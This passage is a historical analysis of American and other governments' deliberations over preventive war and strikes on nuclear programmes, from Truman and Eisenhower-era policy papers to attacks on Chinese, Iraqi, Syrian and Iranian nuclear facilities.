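The argument became public two months into the Korean War. On 25 August 1950, Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, told an audience at the Boston Navy Yard that the United States should pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace." He admitted that this would make the country "an initiator of a war of aggression," a role he called new to a true democracy. He said Americans would win a proud title as "the first aggressors for peace."

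Unlike Anderson, Matthews did not pretend that attack was defence. The administration disowned the speech, and Truman called Matthews to rebuke him. The *New York Times* columnist Hanson Baldwin suspected that Matthews had been testing opinion for his superior, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, who Baldwin said had been promoting preventive war in private conversations around Washington. If Baldwin was right, preventive war had support at the top of the Defense Department, but the charge rests on his word.

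Anderson's case followed within a week. *Preventive Attack in the 1990s?* (Prebeck, 1993), a thesis by an Air Force missile officer, describes what happened. At the end of August, a local journalist, Allen Rankin, brought Anderson an advance copy of a column in which Drew Pearson accused him of indoctrinating his students with the idea of an immediate attack on Russia. Anderson refused to answer Pearson but invited Rankin in to talk, believing the conversation was off the record.

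On 1 September the *Montgomery Advertiser* reported Anderson's talk on its front page. Anderson had said that, given the order, he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". He said he thought that when he went up to Christ, he could explain why he had wanted to do it "now—before it's too late", because he would have saved civilisation. Vandenberg removed him from the college the same day. Gentile writes that Anderson had publicly challenged the official policy of containment and terrified the American people.

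Prebeck found no mention of preventive war in Anderson's recorded lectures, whereas Gentile considers the lectures a step toward the 1950 interview. Both can be right, because Anderson denied that he wanted preventive war and so could have taught the whole argument without using the term. On 6 August 1945, the day of Hiroshima, he told an interviewer that the United States should order any nation that threatened the peace to stop, and bomb it if it did not. This was a conditional threat, much like the one Russell proposed that autumn. By 1950 Anderson was talking about an attack without conditions.

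The day after Anderson's removal, Bernard Brodie, one of the first civilian strategists to study the atomic bomb, wrote to him that the affair had put Anderson's view before the nation "in a much more forceful and commanding way" than would otherwise have been possible. Gentile takes this as a sign that Brodie understood the logic of Anderson's position. Brodie may also have been offering kindness to a man who had just lost his job, and the sentence does not show that he agreed with Anderson.

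### How many people agreed with them?

Brodie later recalled that preventive war was a live issue before 1950 among "a very small but earnest minority" of Americans. Truman remembered many advocates in the armed services, and Gentile writes that the idea became widespread. The estimates differ partly because people counted different things. Many officers were willing to strike when a Soviet attack seemed near, but far fewer are on record as wanting to start a war while there was still peace.

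Support for using atomic weapons first is not necessarily support for preventive war, because a country can use them first in a war that its enemy began. Prebeck cites polls in which 70 per cent of Americans in August 1949, and 66 per cent in February 1951, favoured using atomic weapons first, and concludes that the public supported preventive war. When Gallup asked directly in September 1954 whether the United States should go to war with Russia while it still had the advantage, 13 per cent agreed and 76 per cent disagreed. Prebeck thinks opinion had changed since 1950, but the difference between the questions could account for much of the gap.

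He also suggests that the public talk was a bluff, meant to deter Moscow from widening the war in Korea. Truman's behaviour counts against this. He rebuked one of the men who made the threat and let the Air Force dismiss the other, and he had little reason to do either if he wanted Moscow to believe it.

### Bombs, bombers and targets

For most of these years, the United States could not have carried out the attack its planners thought necessary. The table compares the stockpile figures in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* with the older estimates that Prebeck used. Lackey's low figures for the years of the American nuclear monopoly match the older estimates.

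| Year | American bombs (Gartner) | American bombs (Prebeck) | Soviet bombs (Prebeck) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 32 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 110 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 235 | 250 | 1 |
| 1950 | 369 | 350 | 5 |

Early military estimates of how many bombs a war would take were far higher. In September 1945 the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 and ideally 466, in a study that Norstad (1945) sent to Groves for comment. Groves replied that the numbers were excessive. The first joint war plan, in 1946, called for 196 bombs on 20 cities. The planners had no reliable information about the stockpile and assumed there were plenty. In 1947 the Joint Chiefs thought they would need 400 bombs to win, while Kenney thought 200 would be enough. By Gartner's figures, the American stockpile passed 200 in 1949, the year the monopoly ended, and did not pass 400 until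 1951.

Bombers were scarce too. Prebeck counts 27 that could carry an atomic bomb in 1946 and the same number in mid-1947, out of about 160 B-29s in Strategic Air Command. By January 1949 there were more than 120, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website. They would have flown deep into the Soviet Union without fighter escorts, and the 1946 planners expected to lose up to 35 per cent of the attacking force.

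The crews would also have had trouble finding their targets. The best information came from captured German records and photographs, which covered only the regions Germany had occupied. Most of the important targets lay further east. Houghton, in a dissertation on atomic intelligence, judges that the American effort to follow the Soviet programme failed completely at collecting, analysing and passing on information.

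In May 1949 a committee headed by the Air Force general Hubert Harmon reported on the likely effects of an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities. It expected the attack to destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but have little effect on the public's will. It warned that the bombing might even confirm Soviet propaganda about the United States, "unify the people, and increase their will to fight." The committee still favoured using the bomb, because nothing else could do serious damage so quickly. Gentile thinks this reasoning made striking first look credible, but speed is a reason to use the bomb early in a war regardless of which side starts it.

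The Harmon Report's finding that atomic attacks on seventy cities would not have brought surrender does not fully rebut Groves or Anderson, who had a smaller target in mind, the Soviet atomic plants. A few bombs might have destroyed those. Before August 1949 the Soviets could not have retaliated with atomic weapons, but the Air Force had little idea where the plants were. A year later Anderson spoke as if the Air Force knew their locations, but by then the Soviets had atomic bombs.

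Time's *Background For War* (1950), written for readers who had just heard about Matthews and Anderson, conceded that American superiority would never be greater and that the Russians might soon have a couple of hundred bombs. But it said that by "nests" Anderson obviously meant factories, and that he could hardly hope to destroy the bombs already made and hidden. *Time* guessed that there were between 10 and 60 of these, while the estimate in Prebeck's table is five. The magazine also expected that the Soviet army would meanwhile take Western Europe, which it thought was worth more to the Russians than every target the United States could bomb in Russia.

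## How the Truman and Eisenhower administrations considered and rejected preventive war

By the time Matthews and Anderson spoke out in 1950, officials in Washington had already considered preventive war in secret and advised against it in *NSC 68*, a National Security Council paper of April 1950. The paper, drafted under Paul Nitze, the head of the State Department's planning staff, warned of a possible Soviet surprise attack within four or five years. According to *NSC-68*, a chapter in the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, Truman approved the paper only after the Korean War began that June, and his decision tripled the defence budget for the next fiscal year.

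NSC 68 compared four courses for the United States: continuing its existing programmes, withdrawing into the Western Hemisphere, going to war soon, or arming itself and its allies much faster. It argued that the existing programmes would end in a slow retreat, because American military strength was falling relative to Soviet strength, and that withdrawal would give the Soviet Union most of Europe and Asia.

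The drafters also expected withdrawal to make preventive war more tempting. Americans left alone against a much larger Soviet empire might come to favour a surprise attack in a desperate attempt to restore the balance of power. The drafters doubted that the Soviets would wait for such an attack before launching their own. Even if the American attack succeeded, the United States would have to restore order across a continent that Soviet armies had occupied for years, which the drafters thought it would probably fail to do.

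### The case against war in NSC-68

NSC 68 defined "preventive" war as any military attack "not provoked by a military attack upon us or our allies", which also covered preemptive attacks. Some supporters of preventive war argued that the Soviet Union was already at war with the West and held back its armies only because that suited it, so the United States should act accordingly. General Kenney had said much the same to Vandenberg. Others argued that democracies mobilise properly only in the crisis of war, and so would never stop Soviet expansion in peacetime. NSC 68 called this "a powerful argument in the light of history", and answered only that the free world had to prove it wrong.

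The case for war depended on the assumption that an American attack could gain a decisive advantage and perhaps a quick victory. NSC 68 doubted this, for much the same reason as the Harmon committee a year earlier. The United States could attack only with atomic weapons, which alone would not make the Kremlin surrender. Soviet forces could still take most or all of Europe and Asia, and the long war that followed would destroy the free institutions of Western Europe.

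NSC-68's other objections did not depend on the number of bombs. The paper predicted that Americans would support the war once it began, but that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive". Many people would doubt that the war was just, or that the government had honestly tried every reasonable way of reaching a settlement. Such doubts would be more common abroad, especially in Western Europe after a Soviet occupation, because the occupiers would have killed the most articulate anti-Communists. The victors would then struggle to build a stable international order. Victory would bring the United States "little if at all closer to victory in the fundamental ideological conflict."

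This last objection affects how to read s, the chance that a strike works, in the closing-window formula. Better bombers will raise the chance of destroying the targets, but if a strike works only when the war removes the danger that led to it, s can stay low even after complete military success. The military objection was less durable, since a larger American arsenal might have overcome it for a few years, and the drafters were about to recommend a rapid military build-up.

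The drafters allowed one exception, for an attack that was "demonstrably" an answer to "a blow which is on its way or about to be delivered". They said American forces should be alert enough to strike before the Soviet blow landed, if possible. LeMay described preemption in the same way. By requiring proof, the drafters also set a stricter standard than the Crossroads board, which had not defined "incipient attack".

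### Atomic superiority as cover for rearmament

NSC-68 also ruled out a conditional threat, though only in passing and without argument. It listed among the "present realities" that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force the Soviet Union into acceptable agreements. Without such a threat, it said, the only possible general settlement was a division into spheres of influence, which Moscow would exploit.

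The drafters were not sure they wanted the agreement on atomic energy that Russell would have threatened war to get. On its own, it would disarm the United States more than the Soviet Union and might leave Western Europe open to the larger Soviet army, so they wanted limits on other forces at the same time. Even if Moscow accepted both without changing its other policies, they wrote, the United States would have to think very carefully before agreeing.

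The drafters preferred to rearm while American atomic superiority discouraged Soviet aggression and gave the West time to build the forces it lacked. They thought a disastrous situation might arise in 1954 if nothing changed, but that prompt action could delay it and give the Soviet system time to change. This is a closing-window argument for arming rather than attacking. In the formula's terms, the drafters hoped to lower q, the chance that waiting ends in catastrophe.

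The economic figures in NSC-68 supported the case against preventive war, because a country much richer than its rival has less to fear from waiting, provided it is willing to spend the money. In 1949 the United States spent 6 per cent of a national product of $255 billion on its armed forces, or about $15 billion. The Soviet Union spent 14 per cent of about $65 billion, or about $9 billion, though it got more fighting power for each dollar. NSC-68 estimated that in an emergency the United States could raise its military spending several times over, while the Soviet Union could increase the share it gave to arms and investment by only a quarter.

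Truman gave the public a simpler reason for rejecting preventive war. In a radio address on 1 September 1950, the day Vandenberg removed Anderson, he called it a weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries.

### Project Solarium

Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953 and ordered a review of the whole strategy that spring. In *Memorandum by the President to the Secretary of State*, Eisenhower (1953) asked for staff to work on it for about six weeks at the National War College. The organisers called the review Project Solarium and suggested the cover story that participants were reviewing education in national security.

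Three task forces each had to make the best case for a different policy. Lay (1953) passed on summaries of their work that July in *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)*.

| Task force | Policy | Whom time favours | General war |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strengthen the allies and exploit Soviet weaknesses by political and economic means | The West, if it builds up and keeps its strength | Risk it to stop Soviet expansion, but otherwise do not make it much more likely |
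| B | Draw a line around the Soviet bloc and announce that any military advance across it means general war | The West, if changes inside the bloc can help it | Threaten it to keep the peace |
| C | Break up the Soviet bloc through propaganda, covert action and limited military operations | The Soviet Union, unless the United States acts | Accept a greater risk of it, but do not start it |

The disagreement about time arose partly because Task Force A, under George Kennan, had instructions to assume that time could help the West. Task Force C said it had reached the opposite conclusion by studying the Soviet threat.

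Only Task Force B discussed preventive war by name. Its members wrote that atomic weapons left the United States with two main alternatives, a preventive war while it was still far ahead or a policy that would secure the longest possible peace. They added "Preventive war is rejected" without giving a reason. Their own policy rested on a threat of general war, as Russell's did, but it required the Soviets only to keep their armies where they were, whereas Russell would have required them to give up their sovereignty.

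Task Force C came closer to preventive war. It thought the Soviet Union would need five years before it could deal the United States a destructive blow, and it wanted to use those years to pursue aims that existing policy reserved for wartime, including an end to Soviet rule outside Russia's traditional borders. Existing policy was to reduce Soviet power "without unduly risking a general war". Task Force C changed this to "without, however, initiating general war", which permitted almost any risk short of starting one. It proposed using Chinese Nationalist troops to capture the island of Hainan, and telling the allies about the full plan only gradually, as successes came. It estimated the cost at about $60 billion a year at first, compared with roughly $40 billion a year in the long run for Task Force A's policy.

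As Eisenhower listened to the case for rolling back Soviet power, he pencilled a note: "Global war as a defense of freedom. Almost contradiction in terms."

### Eisenhower's question to Dulles

In September 1953, a few weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first hydrogen bomb, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles suggested a spectacular effort to reduce world tensions. Eisenhower explained his reasoning in a reply memorandum, published in the *United States National Security Policy* chapter of the official series *Foreign Relations of the United States*.

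1. The Soviet leaders know what these weapons can do. If they still refuse to make an honest effort at international control, it is fair to assume that they are considering using them aggressively.
2. The United States must therefore be ready at any moment to inflict a greater loss than it could suffer.
3. This would deter an attack, but the contest might go on indefinitely.
4. Its cost would then drive the country either to war or "into some form of dictatorial government."
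5. In that case the government would have to consider whether its "duty to future generations" obliged it to start a war at a moment of its own choosing.

Eisenhower feared that the United States might ruin its own freedom by arming against the Soviets for decades. The usual closing-window argument is that the Soviets would attack, or would dictate terms once they were strong enough. In Eisenhower's version, the loss L is a dictatorship at home, which could come about even if deterrence never failed.

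The fourth step is the weakest, because Task Force A had told Eisenhower two months earlier that there was "no question" the economy could bear its programme for ten years or more. The first step is also doubtful, because the Soviets' objections to the Baruch Plan had shown that they had less sinister reasons to reject international control.

Eisenhower did not answer his question in the memorandum. Historians generally agree that he rejected preventive war, and his next actions support that view. Within days he was suggesting that both powers give some of their nuclear material to an international pool for peaceful use, an idea he developed into his "Atoms for Peace" speech that December. But he was reluctant to rule out force in writing. When the State Department wanted a new policy paper to forbid "aggressive actions involving force against Soviet bloc territory", he said he would personally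 prefer to see the paragraph removed.

The National Security Council (1953) adopted that paper, NSC 162/2, on 29 October. It made nuclear retaliation the main deterrent, partly because bombs were cheaper than large armies. The country could therefore keep up its defense for longer without becoming the garrison state Eisenhower feared. The paper still set a deadline, but for negotiation. The United States was to be in a position to bargain with the Soviets before both sides had plenty of nuclear weapons.

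### Two military studies in 1954

The question came up again in May 1954, when the Advance Study Group, a planning staff for the Joint Chiefs, briefed Eisenhower on a paper about the growing Soviet arsenal. The paper suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war with the Soviet Union in the near future, before Soviet hydrogen weapons became a real menace. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, objected that this went against every principle on which the country had been founded.

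Meanwhile, officers at the Air University in Alabama, the parent institution of the college that Anderson had run, were working on a more elaborate plan called Project Control. In *War Gaming Project Control* (1954), an exchange of memoranda between the U.S. Air Force and the CIA, General Richard Lindsay described its purpose as planning operations "to control Russia", so that the Soviet Union would behave as American policy required. The plan had three phases.

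- Persuasion: cold war measures and small wars on the edges of the Soviet bloc.
- Pressure: limited war and, if necessary, general war.
- Administration: running the country afterwards.

Colonel Raymond Sleeper led the project, and more than a hundred students worked on it. They tested the idea of control from the air against the history of Germany and Japan before applying it to the Soviet Union. In the persuasion phase, American aircraft would patrol close to Soviet territory and fly deep into it to take photographs, while diplomats pressed for the unification of Germany and an end to the Iron Curtain. If this failed, the Air Force would apply gradually increasing force, mainly against military targets and especially Soviet long-range bombers, in the hope of early negotiations.

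The officers assumed that American superiority would last until at least 1957 and that coercion would stop working once the Soviets caught up. Like the Crossroads board in 1947, they also wanted to redefine aggression to include clear signs that the Soviets were preparing to attack.

Project Control was therefore a staged, conditional threat that could be made only for a limited time. Its own research gave good reason to doubt that the threat would succeed. After some argument, the officers concluded that Soviet leaders put the Communist regime's survival and internal security ahead of world conquest. But the officers also studied which groups in Soviet society might replace the Communists, and hoped to help a new government into power. A regime concerned first with its survival may make concessions on Germany, but it has little reason to yield to people who are planning to replace it.

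In the late spring and summer of 1954, Sleeper briefed the Secretary of Defense, the director of the CIA and other senior officials. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought the United States had the military strength to carry out the plan and wanted it sent to the White House, but he believed it would be practical only if the allies agreed unanimously. The Air Force planned a four-month war game of the persuasion phase. The CIA agreed to take part but instructed its staff in an internal memorandum to make clear that they were not endorsing the results. Sleeper returned to a bomber unit that year, and without him the proposals soon faded.

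### "An impossibility today"

On 11 August 1954, three months after Eisenhower heard the Advance Study Group's briefing, Ray Scherer of NBC asked him about the growing number of suggestions, some from "people in high places", that the country should start a preventive war. Eisenhower (1954), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that he had first heard the term in the early days of Hitler. If it meant anything, he said, it meant a quick police action to avoid a terrible cataclysm later. Nuclear weapons had made that "an impossibility today", because the war would leave several cities in ruins and many thousands of people dead and mangled. "That isn't preventive war; that is war," he said, adding that he would not listen seriously to anyone who came in and talked about such a thing.

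Eisenhower's answer has a logical gap. He did not say whose cities he meant, and an advocate of preventive war could have accepted everything he said about the ruins and replied that a war that destroyed several cities could still prevent a later one that would destroy several hundred. To refute this, Eisenhower would have needed to argue that the later war was unlikely, or that the early one would not prevent it.

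Later in the same conference Chalmers Roberts of the *Washington Post* asked Eisenhower whether his objections were only military. Eisenhower answered with a story from a Conan Doyle novel about a monk who had seven reasons for leaving the church. The first was that he had been thrown out, so nobody needed to hear the other six. Eisenhower said there were "all sorts of reasons, moral and political and everything else", but the idea was so unthinkable that he had seen no use in going further. His answer makes it hard to know how much these other reasons mattered to him. If he had thought the moral case decisive, he could have given it first, as Truman did in 1950.

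### The policy papers of late 1954

That December the Planning Board sent the National Security Council a draft of its next basic policy, NSC 5440 (National Security Council, 1954). The board wrote that Washington and its allies had to reject both preventive war and "acts intended to provoke war." Rejecting provocation also ruled out the Advance Study Group's suggestion from May, since a government can bring on a war without openly starting it. The version the Council adopted in January 1955, NSC 5501, kept the sentence.

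The board saw only two ways to stop the growth of Soviet nuclear power: an agreement that both sides could accept or large-scale military action. It ruled out starting such action because neither the United States nor its major allies would accept it. The allies' position mattered because they supplied the air bases and much of the manpower on which American strategy depended.

A bracketed passage, which the board's members had not yet agreed on, gave further reasons for avoiding provocation. If the government provoked a war, it might lose the public support it needed to fight. And if Soviet leaders concluded that the United States was determined to attack, they might feel they had no choice but to attack first, at a time that suited them. Any serious plan for preventive war carries this risk, because the preparations may convince the other side that war is certain.

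The forecast had changed more than anything else since 1950, when NSC-68 named 1954 as the year of danger. At the end of 1954, the Planning Board thought the Soviet Union could already do serious damage to the United States and would almost certainly be able to deliver a crippling blow within about five years. But it considered a deliberate Soviet attack unlikely in that time, as long as the West stayed strong and determined. The board argued that Soviet leaders would not be tempted to use this power unless they believed they could escape retaliation. It expected "mutual deterrence", in which neither side would deliberately start a general war, though one might still start by miscalculation.

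In the formula, this means c was rising, as advocates of an early strike had warned, but officials had also lowered their estimate of q. A higher c alone would have given them a reason to regret not striking sooner, but a low enough q removed that reason.

The board still wrote that the United States had to be ready to risk general war if the only alternative was accepting Communist aggression. It also refused to rule out using nuclear weapons in a local war.

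### The reasons that officials gave

The table lists only the reasons against preventive war that appear in each document. It omits Eisenhower's memorandum to Dulles because the memorandum gives a reason to consider such a war and none to reject it. NSC-68 is the only document in the table that discusses what would follow victory, although the Air University's officers made this the third phase of their plan.

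| Document | Military | Moral | Allied | Political | After victory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSC-68, April 1950 | Atomic attack would not force surrender, and Soviet forces could take most of Europe and Asia | Responsibility for a surprise attack would be corrosive, and many would doubt that the war was just | War would cripple Western Europe, where doubts about its justice would be strongest | The idea is generally unacceptable to Americans | A stable international order would be hard to build, and the ideological conflict would remain |
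| Solarium, Task Force B, July 1953 | None | None | None | None, beyond a preference for the longest possible peace | None |
| Eisenhower's press conference, August 1954 | Nuclear weapons would leave cities in ruins | Mentioned but not explained | None | Mentioned but not explained | None |
| NSC 5440, December 1954 | Total war would threaten the survival of both sides | None | Major allies would not accept it | The United States would not accept it; in brackets, provocation could cost public support and lead the Soviets to attack first | None |

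## Attacks on nuclear programmes: China, Iraq and Iran

Several governments have attacked weaker countries' nuclear plants, much as General Groves suggested in 1946. Such a raid takes far fewer forces than a war with a great power and may be over in minutes. These attacks provide some evidence of how often a strike removes the danger, which Russell and Anderson could only guess at.

### China, 1963 and 1964

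President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s", according to one of his advisers. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) used declassified papers to reconstruct how his administration looked for a way to prevent it.

In February 1963 Paul Nitze, who had overseen the drafting of NSC-68 and now worked at the Pentagon, asked the Joint Chiefs how the United States might persuade or force China to accept a ban on nuclear tests. The options they listed ranged from propaganda and sabotage to a naval blockade, air attacks on nuclear plants and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. Curtis LeMay, then acting chairman, called overt force "unrealistic" in his covering memorandum. He warned that China might sign a treaty under pressure and then ignore it, and that an American attack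 carried a serious risk of retaliation and a wider war. He thought the odds of success would be much better if the Soviet Union helped or at least approved.

Kennedy hoped the Soviet Union would help stop China's nuclear programme, because it had fallen out with China and no longer assisted the programme. In May his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised the matter with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who refused to discuss it. In July Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate the test ban and find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Harriman secured a treaty but no help on China. Khrushchev told him that a China with nuclear weapons would become "more restrained". It would also have been politically difficult for Khrushchev to plot with Washington against another Communist state.

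The Americans went on planning without him. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men as far inland as Baotou, the site of a suspected reactor, without being shot down. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for a conventional air attack. It required many sorties, which is probably why they also proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

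Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, was the first civilian official to examine the idea in detail. He wrote two studies. In the first, circulated in October 1963, he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia, because American forces could devastate China and China could not reply in kind. He expected Chinese leaders to remain cautious. In the second, finished in April 1964, he considered an attack and found four main objections.

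- American intelligence might not have found all the important targets.
- An attack would only "buy some time", perhaps four or five years. China would probably start again underground, with stronger air defences.
- China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia.
- An unprovoked attack would do the United States great political harm abroad.

He also saw a real advantage in that India would lose its most immediate reason to build a bomb, and Japan might too. In the closing-window formula, his first study lowered the estimate of q, the chance that waiting ends in catastrophe. His second lowered the estimate of s, the chance that a strike works, and raised the expected harm from trying.

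On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that a Chinese test would be better than "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and he agreed the same day. They did not rule out an attack if fighting with China broke out for some other reason. They also wanted to approach Moscow again, but ten days later Dobrynin told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance for the Soviet Union or the United States. Johnson had several reasons to hold back, as he was running for election as the candidate of peace and wanted no confrontation with China. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

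The test showed that American planners had misunderstood China's programme. Analysts had assumed that the first bomb would use plutonium, and thought they had found the reactor for it at Baotou. The bomb instead used enriched uranium, which contains a higher share than natural uranium of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Baotou was a uranium processing plant, and the enriched uranium came from Lanzhou, a site that Robert Johnson had been told might never be finished. Commandos who destroyed Baotou would have left the enrichment plant and its uranium untouched. The test also came earlier than expected, as an intelligence estimate in late August had put it no earlier than 1965.

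Burr and Richelson conclude that the officials who predicted a cautious China were far more accurate than Kennedy and Bundy. China did fight Soviet troops on their common border in 1969, and Moscow then threatened China's nuclear sites, but China never launched the onslaught on its neighbours that Washington had feared. Robert Johnson's argument in favour of attacking has also held up fairly well, since India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and Pakistan followed in 1998. But if his estimate of the delay was right, China would still have had nuclear weapons by about 1969 after an attack in 1964, and it would have had a new grievance against the United States.

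### Iraq and the Osirak reactor

Israel attacked Iraq's nuclear programme on 7 June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France. Iranian jets had bombed the reactor in September 1980, early in the Iran-Iraq War, but did little damage. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that the Israeli raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that without the raid Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and brought about another Holocaust.

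Bombing the reactor once it was running might have spread radioactive material, so Israel argued that it had to strike before then. The Modern War Institute at West Point judges the raid a success by Israel's stated aim, because it destroyed the reactor and ended any weapons work that depended on it.

Advocates of preventive strikes cite Osirak more than any other case, and some writers on AI have used it as a precedent for strikes on datacenters. They argue that without the raid Iraq might have had a bomb by 1991, when it faced an American-led army over Kuwait. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, gives three reasons to doubt this. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons. The French technicians and the inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would probably have noticed any attempt to do so. And the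 raid may have made Saddam more determined to get a bomb.

The third reason has since gained support from Iraqi sources. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, found that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said that the staff grew from about 400 to 7,000, though other experts have questioned his reliability. Braut-Hegghammer also found that the loss of the reactor forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Even so, ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb, despite gross inefficiency.

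Israel's raid made it harder for Iraq to build a bomb, but it also made Iraq more eager to build one. Which effect mattered more depends on what Saddam would have done with a working reactor, which nobody can know. He wanted military power and might have started a weapons programme later anyway. But the raid led Iraq to replace a reactor that inspectors visited with a programme they did not know about. Iraq failed to finish its bomb largely because Saddam invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, which Israel could not have counted on in 1981.

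The United Nations Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid in Resolution 487, twelve days after it happened. The Council called the attack a clear violation of the Charter, said that Iraq had a right to redress, and urged Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to IAEA inspection, but it imposed no sanctions. When Israel bombed another reactor in September 2007, at al Kibar in Syria, few governments complained. The Office of Net Assessment study describes Osirak as part of a "confusing and contradictory" record on how much preemption the world will tolerate.

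### Iran from June 2025

Osirak was a single reactor, but Iran had spread its nuclear work over many sites and put some of it underground, as Robert Johnson had expected China to do after an attack. More than a decade before the attacks of 2025, Fuhrmann listed six Iranian facilities that an attacker would probably have to destroy, and warned that this made success much less likely than in Iraq or Syria.

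Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June with attacks on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that the IAEA knew to be working (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iranian officials counted more than a thousand dead in Iran, about a hundred times the toll at Osirak.

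Estimates of the delay differed widely. President Trump said the enrichment plants had been "completely and totally obliterated". A preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked within days, put the delay at a few months. In early July, a Pentagon spokesman put it at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

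These estimates are hard to check because nobody outside Iran can account for its enriched uranium. The EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, puts the stock in June 2025 at 440 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent. Weapons usually need uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. By the IAEA's rule of thumb, the stock is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriches it further. Most of the enrichment work comes in the early stages, so a fairly small plant could do the rest.

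On 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing, Iran told the IAEA that it had a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency had planned to inspect it on 13 June, but the attack prevented the inspection. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in a network of tunnels that the attackers also bombed.

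Inspections partly recovered and then collapsed again.

- November 2025: the IAEA (2025) reported that its inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the June attacks had missed. Iran still kept them out of the bombed ones.
- 28 February 2026: a second war began, in which attackers again hit nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).
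- September 2026: Grossi said that inspectors had had virtually no access for six months.
- November 2026: Grossi told the IAEA's board that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr, an undamaged nuclear power station.

At that November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept the inspectors out. Iran replied that it could not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats, but would resume its obligations once conditions allowed, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026). Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster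 Press TV.

Najafi has a point about the order of events, since the bombing began on the day of a planned inspection. But Iran had already restricted the IAEA's monitoring in 2021, four years before the attacks, and a threat of war does not explain why it has not even said what happened to the uranium. Having twice failed to prevent an attack, Iran may also hope that its enemies will be more careful if they cannot rule out a hidden bomb.

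### The wider record

States attacked nuclear facilities sixteen times between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important targets were. The table gives examples, mostly from Fuhrmann's survey.

| Target | Attacker | Damage | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
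| Heavy water plant in occupied Norway, 1942–44 | Britain and its allies | The first raid failed; bombing in November 1943 cost a few months' production | Germany tried to ship the heavy water out, and saboteurs sank the ferry |
| Bushehr power station, Iran, 1984 onwards | Iraq | Varied from raid to raid | Iran eventually finished it with Russian help |
| Iraqi nuclear sites, 1991 | United States | Heavy at some plants, none at others that the Americans did not know about | Inspectors found and dismantled the rest of the programme |
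| Al Kibar reactor, Syria, 2007 | Israel | Heavy | Syria bulldozed the site |

The raids that caused the most delay came well before the target was close to having a bomb. International law gives an attacker the least justification at that stage, because no attack by the target is imminent. A government that waits for a stronger legal case will usually face a larger programme with more sites to hit.

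In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps studied why states attack nuclear programmes, using every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities. They found that states are more likely to attack when they think the other government might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive. They found no support for the idea that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attacks.

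Some of the individual decisions do not fit this easily. LeMay worried about retaliation from China. Fuhrmann himself notes that India called off a strike on Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation, and that President George W. Bush refused to bomb al Kibar because he expected "severe blowback". Most likely, a perceived threat leads governments to consider an attack, and fear of the consequences then stops some of them. The findings concern governments' fears, which the Chinese case shows can be wrong.

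### Delay, repetition and inspection

Delaying a nuclear programme is useful if circumstances become more favourable in the meantime. Syria had not rebuilt its reactor by the time civil war broke out in 2011, so the raid on al Kibar is the best example of one that worked as prevention. It worked partly because Syria had only one important plant, built with North Korean help, and could not easily replace it. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that attacking a state with advanced nuclear skills can make the problem worse by driving the programme underground and giving the attacker a false sense of security.

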